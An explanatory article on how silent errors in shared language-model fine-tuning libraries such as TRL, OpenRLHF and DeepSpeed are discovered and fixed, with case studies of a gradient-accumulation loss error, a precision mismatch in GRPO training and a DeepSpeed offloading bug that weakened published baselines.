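# How Errors in Shared Alignment Training Code Are Found and Corrected

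## What shared training code does and how it can be wrong

Fine-tuning is further training that teaches a raw language model, which only continues text, to follow instructions, prefer some kinds of answer to others and decline certain requests. Research groups seldom write all the code for this themselves. They install a shared training library, which is open-source fine-tuning code used by many groups, and supply the model, the data and a page of settings. TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and LLaMA-Factory are among the best known.

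A mistake in a shared training library affects every project that runs the faulty lines. With some mistakes, the run finishes and the training curves look ordinary, but the model has learned something other than what the researchers meant to teach it. How long such mistakes last and how much harm they do is disputed. Understanding the dispute requires a rough picture of what the code computes and which piece of software computes it.

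### One training run, step by step

The instructions for OpenRLHF include sample commands for the main stages of training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The sample command takes up to 500,000 question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, OpenOrca. The code joins each pair into a single string using a chat template, which sets the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. LLaMA Factory's *Easy-to-use LLM fine-tuning framework* lists a separate template for almost every model family it supports. The code then cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each next token. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability. A mask excludes the question from the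 loss, along with the padding that brings short examples up to a common length.

The code uses the loss to compute a gradient, the direction in which to nudge each of the model's weights. The sample command sets one update per 256 examples, but each graphics processor (GPU) handles only two at a time, a micro-batch small enough to fit in memory. With gradient accumulation, the code adds up the gradients of successive micro-batches and changes the weights only after the last one. With eight GPUs, each would process sixteen micro-batches per update. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* describes a smaller case, in which four micro-batches of eight examples should produce the same update as one batch of 32. Because answers differ in length, the code has to divide the summed loss by the total number of answer tokens in all the micro-batches to get the same update.

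Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. It trains a model to produce answers that score well under a reward learned from human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-2, a model of 774 million parameters. They showed people four continuations of a text, asked for the best one, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. Then they trained the language model to maximise

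R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is its average value. It grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the reference, and β sets its weight. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were meaningful. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the writing coherent, since the raters judged only the style. Samples from a run without the penalty contained incoherent strings of "easily" and "instantly" that a sentiment scorer rated highly.

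Policy-gradient methods use the score R to determine how to change the weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains that the code finds which direction to move the weights to make the sampled answer more likely, then scales the step by how good the answer was. This is usually measured by the advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected.

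Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the expectation with an additional network, the value model. It also limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, typically to within 10 or 20% of 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. According to Lambert's *Lecture 4*, the two methods also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO includes it in each token's reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. TRL's version of GRPO leaves the penalty off unless the user sets β. To justify this default, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* cites studies that found the penalty unnecessary for this kind of training.

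Both methods need fresh answers from the current model, thousands per update in a large run. A separate program generates them, most often vLLM, which is designed for fast text generation. In a post for vLLM (2025), the OpenRLHF team reported that generation takes up to 90% of training time for models that reason at length. After each round, the trainer has to copy its new weights into the separate program. Even with identical weights, rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Hugging Face warns that this mismatch biases the gradient and can destabilise training, and TRL applies a correction by default.

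All of this runs on top of a distributed optimizer, usually DeepSpeed or PyTorch's own equivalent, FSDP. It splits the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running statistics across many GPUs, and DeepSpeed can move some of them into ordinary computer memory to free GPU memory. Most users turn it on with a line in a settings file and never read its code.

### Which library rests on which

The libraries have separate names but share many parts. The table is based on each project's documentation, and the counts come from Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), as of 31 March 2026.

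| Library | Training runs on | Text generation | Package downloads a month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Transformers, Accelerate; DeepSpeed or FSDP for large runs | vLLM (optional) | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| OpenRLHF | Transformers, DeepSpeed; also a newer backend, Molt | vLLM | 3,600 | 9,200 |
| verl | PyTorch FSDP or Megatron-LM | vLLM or SGLang | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | TRL, Transformers, Accelerate; DeepSpeed optional | vLLM or SGLang (optional) | 25,600 | 69,000 |

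Neither stars nor downloads measure the number of users well. LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL but less than a hundredth of the downloads, presumably in part because its instructions are to copy the source code instead of installing a package.

The dependencies between these projects matter more than their popularity. A project is downstream of the code it depends on, and that code is upstream of it. DeepSpeed is upstream of TRL and OpenRLHF. TRL is upstream of LLaMA-Factory, which uses it for PPO and several preference methods, and of Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools. verl uses FSDP or Megatron-LM instead of DeepSpeed. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced weak results to an error in DeepSpeed's optimizer code that could affect TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory but not verl.

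Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, says that a renamed argument or changed default in TRL immediately became an incident for two downstream projects, Unsloth and Axolotl. A renamed argument tends to stop the program, but a wrong formula reaches the same projects without stopping anything.

### Where safety training sits in the code

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the technique behind RLHF as a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong hand-written goal can lead to dangerous behaviour and it seemed better to infer the goal from people's judgements. The libraries that now do this training have no separate code for safety, and they process a refusal with the same template, mask, loss and optimizer as a solved equation.

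A run counts as "safety training" mostly because of its data. Developers can include refusals in the SFT examples. They can also include safety judgements in the comparisons that train the reward model. OpenRLHF's sample command for that stage uses a preference dataset whose name ends in "safe_pku", which suggests safety comparisons from Peking University. In the 2019 experiments, the raters' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative. The KL penalty limits how far further training can move the new model from the reference model's behaviour, so it helps preserve good behaviour only if the reference model already behaves well.

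With the wrong chat template, a model may learn its refusals in a format that real users never produce. If the mask fails, the model also trains on the user's side of the conversation, including harmful requests. A reward attached to the wrong token reinforces the wrong thing, and a penalty that the code computes but never applies leaves the drift unchecked. A fault in gradient accumulation can discard or misweight part of any training signal. These effects are inferred from what the code computes, not from observed harms. Safety researchers may also get a wrong result when they compare two training methods, because a fault in the library handicapped one of them.

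### Crashes, visible misbehaviour and silent errors

Crashes are the easiest bugs to deal with, because the program stops and prints an error message that often identifies the line that failed. *Silent* errors cause no crash or warning, so training continues but computes something other than what was intended. *torchtest2* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of 28 reproduced reports about programs written in PyTorch, the framework under all four libraries, 13 raised an exception, nine were silent, and six turned out to be questions rather than bugs. Silent errors therefore made up about two in five of the real bugs, though the sample is small and includes only reports that someone had managed to reproduce.

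A tool that tests only the model could not detect six of the nine silent errors, or 15 of 18 from a second collection. These errors were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the distributed training code or the framework. A shared training library supplies much of that code.

Some errors raise no alarm in the software and still give themselves away in the output. The best-known example comes from the 2019 work at OpenAI. The team was training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, and somebody reorganised the code in a way that flipped the sign of the reward. On its own, that would usually have produced gibberish. Reversing the whole of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the model for low scores and also for straying from the reference. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty too. The published account is short, but its outcome implies that the two reversals of the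 penalty cancelled, leaving

−r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Training therefore pushed the model toward the worst possible ratings, while the penalty kept its English fluent. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the starting text was innocent.

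Anyone could see from one sample, without a diagnostic tool, that something was wrong. But the researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had ended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), like the paper, suggests a remedy borrowed from Toyota, where a worker can pull a cord to halt the assembly line. With a similar mechanism, any rater who saw something badly wrong could have stopped the training.

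A cord like that helps only if somebody can see the fault. Lambert lists several common bugs where training "runs but learns the wrong thing", and few of them would alarm a rater reading the model's output. The code may place the reward at the last slot of a padded sequence instead of at the last token the model wrote. It may use saved, out-of-date probabilities where PPO's ratio calls for the model's current ones, so the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect. It may compute the loss on padding. In each case the model can still improve, but less than it should have or in a slightly different direction.

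The metrics people watch during a training run are of limited help in finding bugs. According to *TTrace* (2025), which proposes a tool for checking distributed training, a faulty program may show much the same loss and gradient sizes as a correct one. A disappointing final score is also weak evidence of a bug, because bad data, an unlucky random seed or a poor learning rate would explain it equally well. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), a study of Keras and TensorFlow, says that users find it difficult to link a suspicious result to a specific bug in the framework.

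It can also be unclear whether the code is wrong at all. A crash is clearly an error, but for silent bugs, *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) finds no universal criterion of correctness, because the right output depends on the function, its inputs and the context of the call. Some reported errors therefore turn out to be design choices, where the code computes something other than what some users expect but its developers intended the result or can defend it.

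### From error to correction

When the community does correct an error in a shared library, the process has roughly these steps:

1. A developer introduces the error, usually in a change meant to do something else.
2. Somebody sees a first symptom, such as a score that is too low or two curves that ought to match and do not.
3. That person reports it, as a rule on the project's issue tracker, the public list where users describe problems and maintainers answer.
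4. Somebody diagnoses it, tracing the symptom to particular lines of code.
5. A developer proposes a fix in a pull request, a change open to review, and the maintainers merge it.
6. The maintainers publish a release that contains the fix.
7. Downstream projects and individual users move to that release.
8. Researchers re-examine the results that the error may have affected.

In 2019 the symptom was obvious and the people who saw it had written the code, so the first few steps took about as long as one training run. In a shared library, the people who take each step may be strangers, and any of them may decide that the problem is someone else's responsibility. Discovery time, which runs from when an error is released to when someone publicly identifies it, covers only the first half of the list.

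The second half can be slow as well. In the autumn of 2026, LLaMA-Factory's requirements still recommended version 0.9.6 of TRL, although TRL's stable release had reached 1.6 by June. Anyone who followed that recommendation would have missed any fixes made between the two versions. As for the last step, Hugging Face says it cannot measure TRL's full downstream use because most deployments are private, so nobody could compile a complete list of the people who should rerun affected work.

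People hold three broad views on how well this works. The first is that wide use finds errors, because when thousands of people run the same code, somebody soon notices a wrong number and a public fix follows. The second is that silent errors survive wide use, because people who see nothing wrong have no reason to look and tend to treat everyone else's reliance on the code as evidence that it works. The third is that most of these errors matter little, because training tolerates small deviations and many alleged errors are design choices. Few people hold any of these views without qualification. A maintainer could easily believe that wide use exposes crashes but lets silent errors in gradients persist.

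## The view that wide use finds errors

The best-known argument for this view is in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond (2002) on how a loose crowd of volunteers built the Linux operating system. Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* explains that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

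Raymond gives several reasons to expect this. Each new user runs the program a little differently, so more users test it in more ways. Users who can read the source code can point to a suspicious line, which helps a developer far more than a complaint that the program misbehaved. A difficult bug also tends to have several symptoms and several ways to trace them to the cause, some much easier than others. A single expert who tries them in turn may well start with a hard one. If a hundred people each try a different one, someone will probably find an easy one, and the small core team (typically one to three people) only has to check the fix and release it.

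The argument rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose that 3,000 people use a library and that each has a one in a thousand chance of noticing a certain error in any given month. The chance that nobody notices it that month is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Few companies could match those odds by assigning their own staff to look. But the result depends heavily on each person's chance of noticing the error. If that chance is one in a million, because the error leaves almost no trace, it will take about 28 years on average for any of the 3,000 to notice it.

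### What the argument takes for granted

Raymond's reasoning needs at least five things to be true:

1. Many people use the code.
2. They use it with varied settings, so some of them reach conditions that the developers never tried.
3. They can read the source code.
4. Reporting a problem costs them little.
5. Somebody among them is able to work out the cause.

The law also depends on a sixth premise, which Raymond does not state, that the error produces a symptom somebody recognises as one. The parallel search starts from a symptom and works backwards. Raymond's evidence for the law has the same limitation. He argues that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, yet Linux machines ran for months or years without stopping. Long running times are good evidence about crashes, but they are little help in detecting a program that keeps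 running while calculating incorrectly.

Torvalds seems to have seen part of the difficulty. Raymond originally wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder. Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that both steps tend to happen fast.

Training libraries easily meet some of these conditions. The popular ones have many users, and anyone with a free account can open an issue. The users are mostly programmers, so many of them should be able to diagnose an error.

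Users' settings vary too, if only because their GPUs have different amounts of memory. But this variety exposes fewer silent errors than crashes. A user whose unusual setting crashes the program knows at once, but if the setting makes the program compute the wrong average, the user sees a single loss curve and has nothing to compare it with. To find the error, somebody has to run two settings that should give the same result and notice that they don't. Two users can rarely do this by comparing their separate runs, because their models and data usually differ too.

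Anyone can read the source, but one training step passes through several packages, and each may look correct by itself. This was true in both of the cases that follow.

### The loss-normalisation error in gradient accumulation

Gradient accumulation is supposed to give the same update as one large batch. For years, Hugging Face's Transformers library, which TRL and many other projects depend on, gave a different update whenever the micro-batches contained different numbers of tokens.

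Take G micro-batches, and let micro-batch i have mᵢ tokens that count towards the loss and a summed loss of Sᵢ. A single large batch gives the average loss per token:

L_full = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

The accumulating code computed this instead:

L_acc = (1/G) × (S₁/m₁ + S₂/m₂ + … + S_G/m_G)

The second formula is a mean of means, which resulted from two steps that were each reasonable. The model's code divided the loss by the number of tokens in the current micro-batch, and the trainer then divided by the number of micro-batches.

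For example, one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The summed losses are 20 and 90, so the average per token is 110/100, or 1.10. The faulty formula averages the two means instead, which gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2, or 1.50. It also changes how much each token contributes to the gradient. In a single large batch, every token has a weight of 1/100. Under the faulty formula, each token has a weight of ½ × 1/10 = 1/20 in the short micro-batch and ½ × 1/90 = 1/180 in the long one, a nine-fold difference. In fine-tuning, the model therefore learns disproportionately from short answers.

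If all the micro-batches have the same number of tokens, m, both formulas reduce to (S₁ + … + S_G)/(Gm) and the error vanishes. Developers usually pack pretraining data, which means they join documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length blocks, so every micro-batch has the same number of tokens and no padding. Teams could train on packed data for years and carefully compare accumulated runs with large-batch runs without finding a discrepancy. The error showed up in fine-tuning, because answers vary in length and the mask removes a different number of tokens from each example.

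Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), the post that made the error widely known, includes a proof of the equal-length case. It also tries to prove that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, which is not true in general. The derivation assumes that every sequence has the same summed loss, so shorter sequences must have a higher loss per token. If the mean losses in the example above were swapped, the faulty formula would still give 1.50, but the correct figure would be 1.90. The faulty loss was higher in Unsloth's own runs, but a user with other data could have seen a loss that was lower than the correct one or almost the same.

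### Three years of reports and two days of repair

People noticed the mismatch repeatedly. On Hugging Face's forum, in *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether averaging over micro-batches was "plain wrong". Someone replied that the loss was already an average over the batch and that averaging again was the natural extension. The user thanked them and wondered whether the remaining differences came from dropout or batch normalisation. On the PyTorch forum, in *Gradient accumulation causes worse generalization*, a user got a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.24 with accumulation and 12.02 without, and suspected a numerical overflow or a small constant in one of the layers. That difference may have had another cause, since such a small effect is hard to trace.

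Other users found both the cause and the fix. In the thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, someone building an image captioner saw first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent, from two settings that should have matched. The user had already switched off dropout, fixed the random seed and stopped shuffling the data. They then worked out the cause using an example of 7 and 10 tokens, and correctly proposed summing the losses and dividing once at the end. The next reply gave general advice on making PyTorch deterministic, and nobody in the thread reported the problem to the library's developers.

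Unsloth dates the first discovery to 2021 and credits it to a user named Zhaofeng. Then, probably in mid-2023 judging by the issue's number, a user called Atry posted a complete diagnosis on the Transformers issue tracker, titled *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*. Atry's example had samples of 11 and 101 tokens. The first token of each is not a prediction target, so each remaining token in the short sample had ten times the weight of one in the long sample. A maintainer agreed that the description was correct. But each model's code computed its own loss and had access to only one micro-batch at a time, and changing every model to return a sum would be "a big breaking change, and would not be an option". Another reply pointed out that the project's automatic tests already checked that accumulated and full batches gave the same results. Those tests must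 have used data on which the two formulas agree, or allowed large differences between the results. A later commenter called the problem critical for language models. After a period without activity, a bot marked the issue as stale.

On 4 October 2024 a user reported the symptom on TRL's issue tracker. The user had trained two small models, SmolLM-135M and Llama 3.2 1B, with the same seed throughout, and found that accumulating gradients over 32 batches of one example gave much worse results than using a single batch of 32. The issue has the labels "question" and "needs more info". Unsloth, which credits Benjamin Marie with rediscovering the problem that month, published its diagnosis on 15 October.

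Unsloth held the effective batch at 16 and varied how much of it came from accumulation. The training loss rose with every increase in the number of accumulation steps. Accumulating at higher precision made no difference, which was evidence against the popular explanation that rounding errors built up as the gradients were added together. When the team removed the division by token count, all the loss curves matched, so the division was the cause. Unsloth also compared the final weights of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained in place of the whole model. The distance from the full-batch result grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as accumulation increased, and the corrected code cut it by more than a factor of ten.

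Hugging Face opened two pull requests the next day. One, by ArthurZucker (2024), reorganised the models' loss functions so they could accept extra information from the trainer. The other, by muellerzr (2024), made the trainer fetch all the micro-batches for an update in advance, count their tokens and pass the total to the loss function. This avoided the breaking change that had stopped the earlier proposal, because a model that didn't receive the total would still work as before. Daniel Han of Unsloth reviewed the code and corrected a denominator in the new test. The maintainers merged it on the evening of 17 October, two days after the diagnosis and 13 days after the report on TRL's tracker.

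Some models still needed their own corrections after the patch, because Transformers keeps a separate copy of much of its code for each model. Hugging Face also still warns that a custom loss function has to use the token total, because otherwise the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps. The people involved disagreed about how much damage the error had done. muellerzr wrote during the review that full fine-tuning with padding did not seem to be affected and that things were "not as bad as they may seem". Four days after the merge, Han, posting as danielhanchen (2024), reported a significant penalty for LoRA training on a Wikipedia dataset and called the problem much worse than he had first expected. A few users doubted that giving each example equal weight was an error at all.

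The record gives Raymond's argument mixed support. It supports his fifth premise, because several strangers found the cause, at least one of them without any help, and the fix was obvious to someone. Once the maintainers decided to act, they worked in public and about as fast as could reasonably be expected, and the person who made the diagnosis checked the code. But the fix came about three years after the first discovery, and for more than a year of that time the right tracker held a correct diagnosis that a maintainer had agreed with.

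So two days is the time from Unsloth's diagnosis to the repair, and it shouldn't be taken as typical. Unsloth's version came with loss curves, a working patch in a competing tool and a large audience, any of which may explain the quick repair. Another reason for the earlier delay, Han wrote, was that many people believed accumulation was exactly equivalent to a full batch, although the 2017 paper behind the technique had shown only that it works on average. Anyone who believed that had no reason to compare the two, and those who did tended to blame the difference on randomness or rounding.

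### Number precision in TRL's reinforcement learning trainers

In the second case, the library's own maintainers found the fault. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Hugging Face built a new version of the GRPO trainer that runs text generation and training separately to save time. To check it, they gave it about the easiest task they could think of. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer, so the best possible policy was to end the answer immediately. They expected a 0.6-billion-parameter model to learn this within a handful of steps, but with the default settings it failed to do so in 100 steps.

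They repeated the experiment with TRL's standard GRPO trainer, which they call battle-tested, and got the same failure, so the new code was not the cause.

The cause was a difference in numerical precision. The trainer computed in FP32, a 32-bit format, while the generator, vLLM, computed in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. This difference made the usual small mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities much larger.

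The mismatch feeds into the ratio of new to old token probability that PPO and GRPO clip, which is meant to measure how far the model has moved. With mismatched precision it becomes

r = exp(α + β)

where α is the real change in the token's log-probability since generation and β is the gap due to rounding alone. Suppose that a token belongs to a better-than-average answer, so training should make it more likely. The model has not changed yet, so α is 0, but rounding has left a gap of β = 0.25. Then r = e^0.25, which is about 1.28. The clipping limit is 1.2. PPO treats any token above that limit as one whose probability has already risen enough, and sets its gradient to exactly zero. The token has not moved at all, and the model learns nothing from it. The same thing happens in reverse to tokens in bad answers when the gap pushes the ratio below 0.8.

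Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. The average size of β in the failing run was 0.076, but for single tokens it reached 3.05, and rare tokens had gaps up to 50 times larger than frequent ones. By the third step, when the model had barely changed, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in a run with matched precision. Because of the lost signal, the deployed model hardly improved, so the generator kept producing the same long answers, which led to the same useless updates. The average reward rose only from −101 to −96, while in the matched run it rose from −109 to −20.

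The diagnosis took a lot of work, even for people who knew the code well and had a task with a known solution. Their first calculation left out clipping for simplicity, and it suggested that the gradient still pointed in almost the right direction (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical). When they measured the gradient that training actually used, the similarity was only around 0.55. They also suspected for a time that rounding exaggerated the reward for some tokens and muted it for others, but they dropped the idea when the weights on tokens turned out the same in good and bad runs. They settled the question with two interventions that each restored learning. The first recomputed the ratio in BF16 and left everything else in FP32. The second raised the clipping limit so high that it never applied, and it worked even though the rounding gap remained. For most users, they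 recommend a setting that makes the trainer calculate in BF16 while storing the weights in FP32.

This case is a problem for the premise about readable source because no line of code was wrong. A reader could have carefully checked the trainer and the generator and approved both. Varying the settings did not reliably reveal the fault either. The mismatched system still learned the task when the learning rate was ten times higher, so the failure depended on both precision and learning rate. On an ordinary task, where nobody knows what score a correct program would reach, most people would probably have blamed the learning rate for a flat reward curve and raised it.

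The wider community deserves some of the credit. Dirhoussi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qi and others, who had already traced unstable reinforcement learning to BF16 rounding and shown that a different 16-bit format, FP16, removed the problem. The TRL team added an explanation of the mechanism and published it with a choice of fixes, so this error too was repaired publicly soon after it was explained. But the maintainers of the standard trainer found its failure because they were testing something else on a problem whose answer they already knew. The trainer's many users could have run the same test at any time, since it needed only a small model and 100 steps.

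## The view that silent errors outlast wide use

Linus's Law depends on someone noticing a symptom, and people who hold the second view think that many errors in training code never produce one. A crash stops a user's work, but when an error makes a model train somewhat worse than it should, the loss still falls and the answers still improve. A correct program would have produced a better score, but nobody has that score for comparison. Lambert tells students that the hardest bugs in reinforcement learning code are "silent implementation mistakes", not errors in the mathematics.

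On this view, extra users add little to the chance of finding a silent error. Users of one library run the same faulty lines, learn from each other's papers what score to expect, and take the library's popularity as a reason to suspect their own data first. Their chances of noticing an error are therefore not independent, although the calculation in which 3,000 users almost certainly notice it assumes they are. If an error lowers everyone's score by a similar amount, the low score comes to seem normal, and thousands of people can miss the error about as easily as one person.

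The best evidence for this view comes from an April 2026 study by Limozin and colleagues. They found two errors that had weakened the standard training method in a series of papers on mathematical reasoning. The more damaging error was in DeepSpeed.

### How DeepSpeed lost most of a batch

Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running statistics for every weight, and these take up more memory than the model itself. With CPU offloading, DeepSpeed holds the optimizer in ordinary computer memory instead of GPU memory. The GPUs still compute the gradients but have to send them to ordinary memory before each update.

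During gradient accumulation, DeepSpeed keeps a running total of the gradients in CPU memory. After the first micro-batch, the GPU copies its gradient there. After each later one, the GPU should fetch the total, add the new gradient and copy the sum back. The faulty code added the gradient but didn't copy the sum back, because the copy command was in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch.

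Suppose an update uses 64 examples, as in Limozin and colleagues' runs, and four GPUs each process two examples at a time. Each GPU then processes eight micro-batches, with gradients g₁ to g₈, and the optimizer should receive the sum of all eight.

1. After micro-batch 1, the GPU copies g₁ to CPU memory.
2. After micro-batch 2, it fetches g₁ and adds g₂. It never stores the sum, and it clears its own copy to make room for the next gradient. The running total is still g₁.
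3. The same thing happens after micro-batches 3 to 7.
4. After micro-batch 8, the GPU holds g₁ + g₈. Because this is the last micro-batch, a separate routine passes whatever the GPU holds to the optimizer.

The optimizer therefore receives g₁ + g₈, and the other six gradients are lost. This reconstruction follows the order of operations in DeepSpeed's source code and fits the paper's abstract, which says the bug drops "intermediate" micro-batches. The main text, however, says that only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer. Either way, training discarded at least three quarters of the batch. But if the last gradient did get through, a quick test with two micro-batches would have passed, because there were no intermediate ones to lose.

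The printed loss showed little sign of the error. The GPUs calculate the loss before any of this copying, so it still covered all 64 examples. It also kept falling, since a gradient from 16 examples points in roughly the same direction as one from 64, only with more noise. The gradient was also too small, at about a quarter of the correct size if the micro-batches' gradients were all the same, or about half if they differed mostly by chance. But Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant shrinkage largely cancels out. A developer's note in Navigara's *DeepSpeed* calls a different scaling error "invisible to scale-invariant Adam" for this reason. The model took steps of about the normal length in a noisier direction, as in ordinary training on a small batch.

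Two symptoms showed up once Limozin and colleagues had a correct run to compare. The average training loss was at the wrong level, and the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, was far too low. Developers can't look up the right gradient norm for a given job. Even the number of machines affects the reported value, so the team ran this comparison on a single machine.

CPU offloading probably also made the error harder to catch. People use it because their GPUs are too small to hold everything, so the users most exposed to the error often could not run the obvious check of training again with offloading off.

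### What the error cost

The second error was the mean-of-means mistake that Hugging Face had fixed in Transformers in October 2024. In OpenRLHF's version, each GPU averaged the loss over its own tokens and the library then averaged across GPUs, so the error arose even without gradient accumulation.

To separate the two errors, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with extra mathematics training, on about 46,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained four variants in OpenRLHF and a fifth in verl, which uses neither DeepSpeed nor OpenRLHF's loss code. They ran each variant three times with different random seeds. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

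| Code used for SFT | Average score | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, loss fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer error accounts for nearly all of the drop in score. Fixing the loss calculation alone gained 0.8 points, no more than the spread between seeds, though it made the training loss less erratic. The agreement between the last two rows is more persuasive than the gain in score, because many changes to a training program can raise a score without correcting anything. With both fixes in, two separately written programs reached nearly the same result. The repaired optimizer also matched DeepSpeed's own version without offloading, in both loss and gradient norm.

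### The comparisons that rested on it

The papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which blend SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage instead of doing one after the other. This is reasonable because a model seldom finds a correct answer to a hard problem by itself, which leaves reinforcement learning little to reward, and worked examples can supply correct answers. Limozin and colleagues examined five such methods: LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT. The papers on all five had reported gains over baselines that included SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

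The table compares the corrected baselines with these methods on six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. The results for LUFFY and ReLIFT are the team's reproductions, and those for the other three methods are the published results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
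| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 |

The ordinary two-stage method beat the best rival by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. It still led on Qwen, with 55.6, when the team cut the reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50. The team estimated that this shorter run needed a little over half of LUFFY's computation. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the full two-stage method scored 59.9, behind SRFT at 62.5 but ahead of the other four.

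The team ran the four-way comparison only on Qwen, so nobody knows how much the two errors lowered Llama's scores, and the 22-point gap on Llama should not be read as the size of the bug. The team attributes the large gap to Llama's original training, which included little mathematics. A separate SFT stage supplies that knowledge first, whereas the mixed methods start with almost no correct answers to reward.

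Code errors did not explain every weak baseline. SRFT used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did for its SFT baseline, and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that setup in verl, without either bug, they got an average of 48.3, the same as the OpenRLHF run with both bugs. With the usual settings, the baseline rose to 53.8, and SRFT's advantage over plain SFT shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

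The five methods' developers do not seem to have replied in public. They could fairly point out that the reproductions of LUFFY and ReLIFT were single runs, and that LUFFY's scored nearly four points below its published 50.1. The original comparison would still fail, because 57.0 also beats the published figure. Limozin and colleagues raise a better objection themselves, which is that a mixed-policy stage might still help a model that has already had proper SFT. Nobody had tried this, because the new methods were meant to replace the two stages with one. The team also could not confirm the exact SFT setup behind ReLIFT or HPT and assumed that both inherited the same problems.

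These results concern mathematical reasoning in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Limozin and colleagues did not test refusals, honesty or any other safety behaviour. Safety training that used DeepSpeed with the same settings would have lost the same gradients, but it is unknown whether the resulting model would have been less safe, or by how much. A model may need far fewer examples to learn to refuse plainly harmful requests than to learn competition mathematics, in which case a smaller effective batch might hardly matter.

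### Why nobody looked

Researchers tend to go over their code when a result is disappointing or far from what they expected, and they often find a mistake. When a result is about what they hoped for, they check less carefully and move on. Errors that push results in a welcome direction therefore survive more often than errors that push the other way, even when everyone involved is honest and competent.

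The mixed-policy papers ran their new methods in verl, which DeepSpeed's error could not affect, but at least some of them trained their SFT baselines with OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory. In those papers, the bug lowered the score that the new method had to beat and left the new method's own score unchanged, so nobody had a reason to be disappointed. If the bug had instead lowered the new method's score by five points, the researchers would probably have searched the code until they found the cause. Because it lowered the baseline, the missing points looked like an improvement, and a few points is about what people expect from a good new method. This is an inference from the researchers' incentives, since published scores do not record how carefully anyone checked a baseline.

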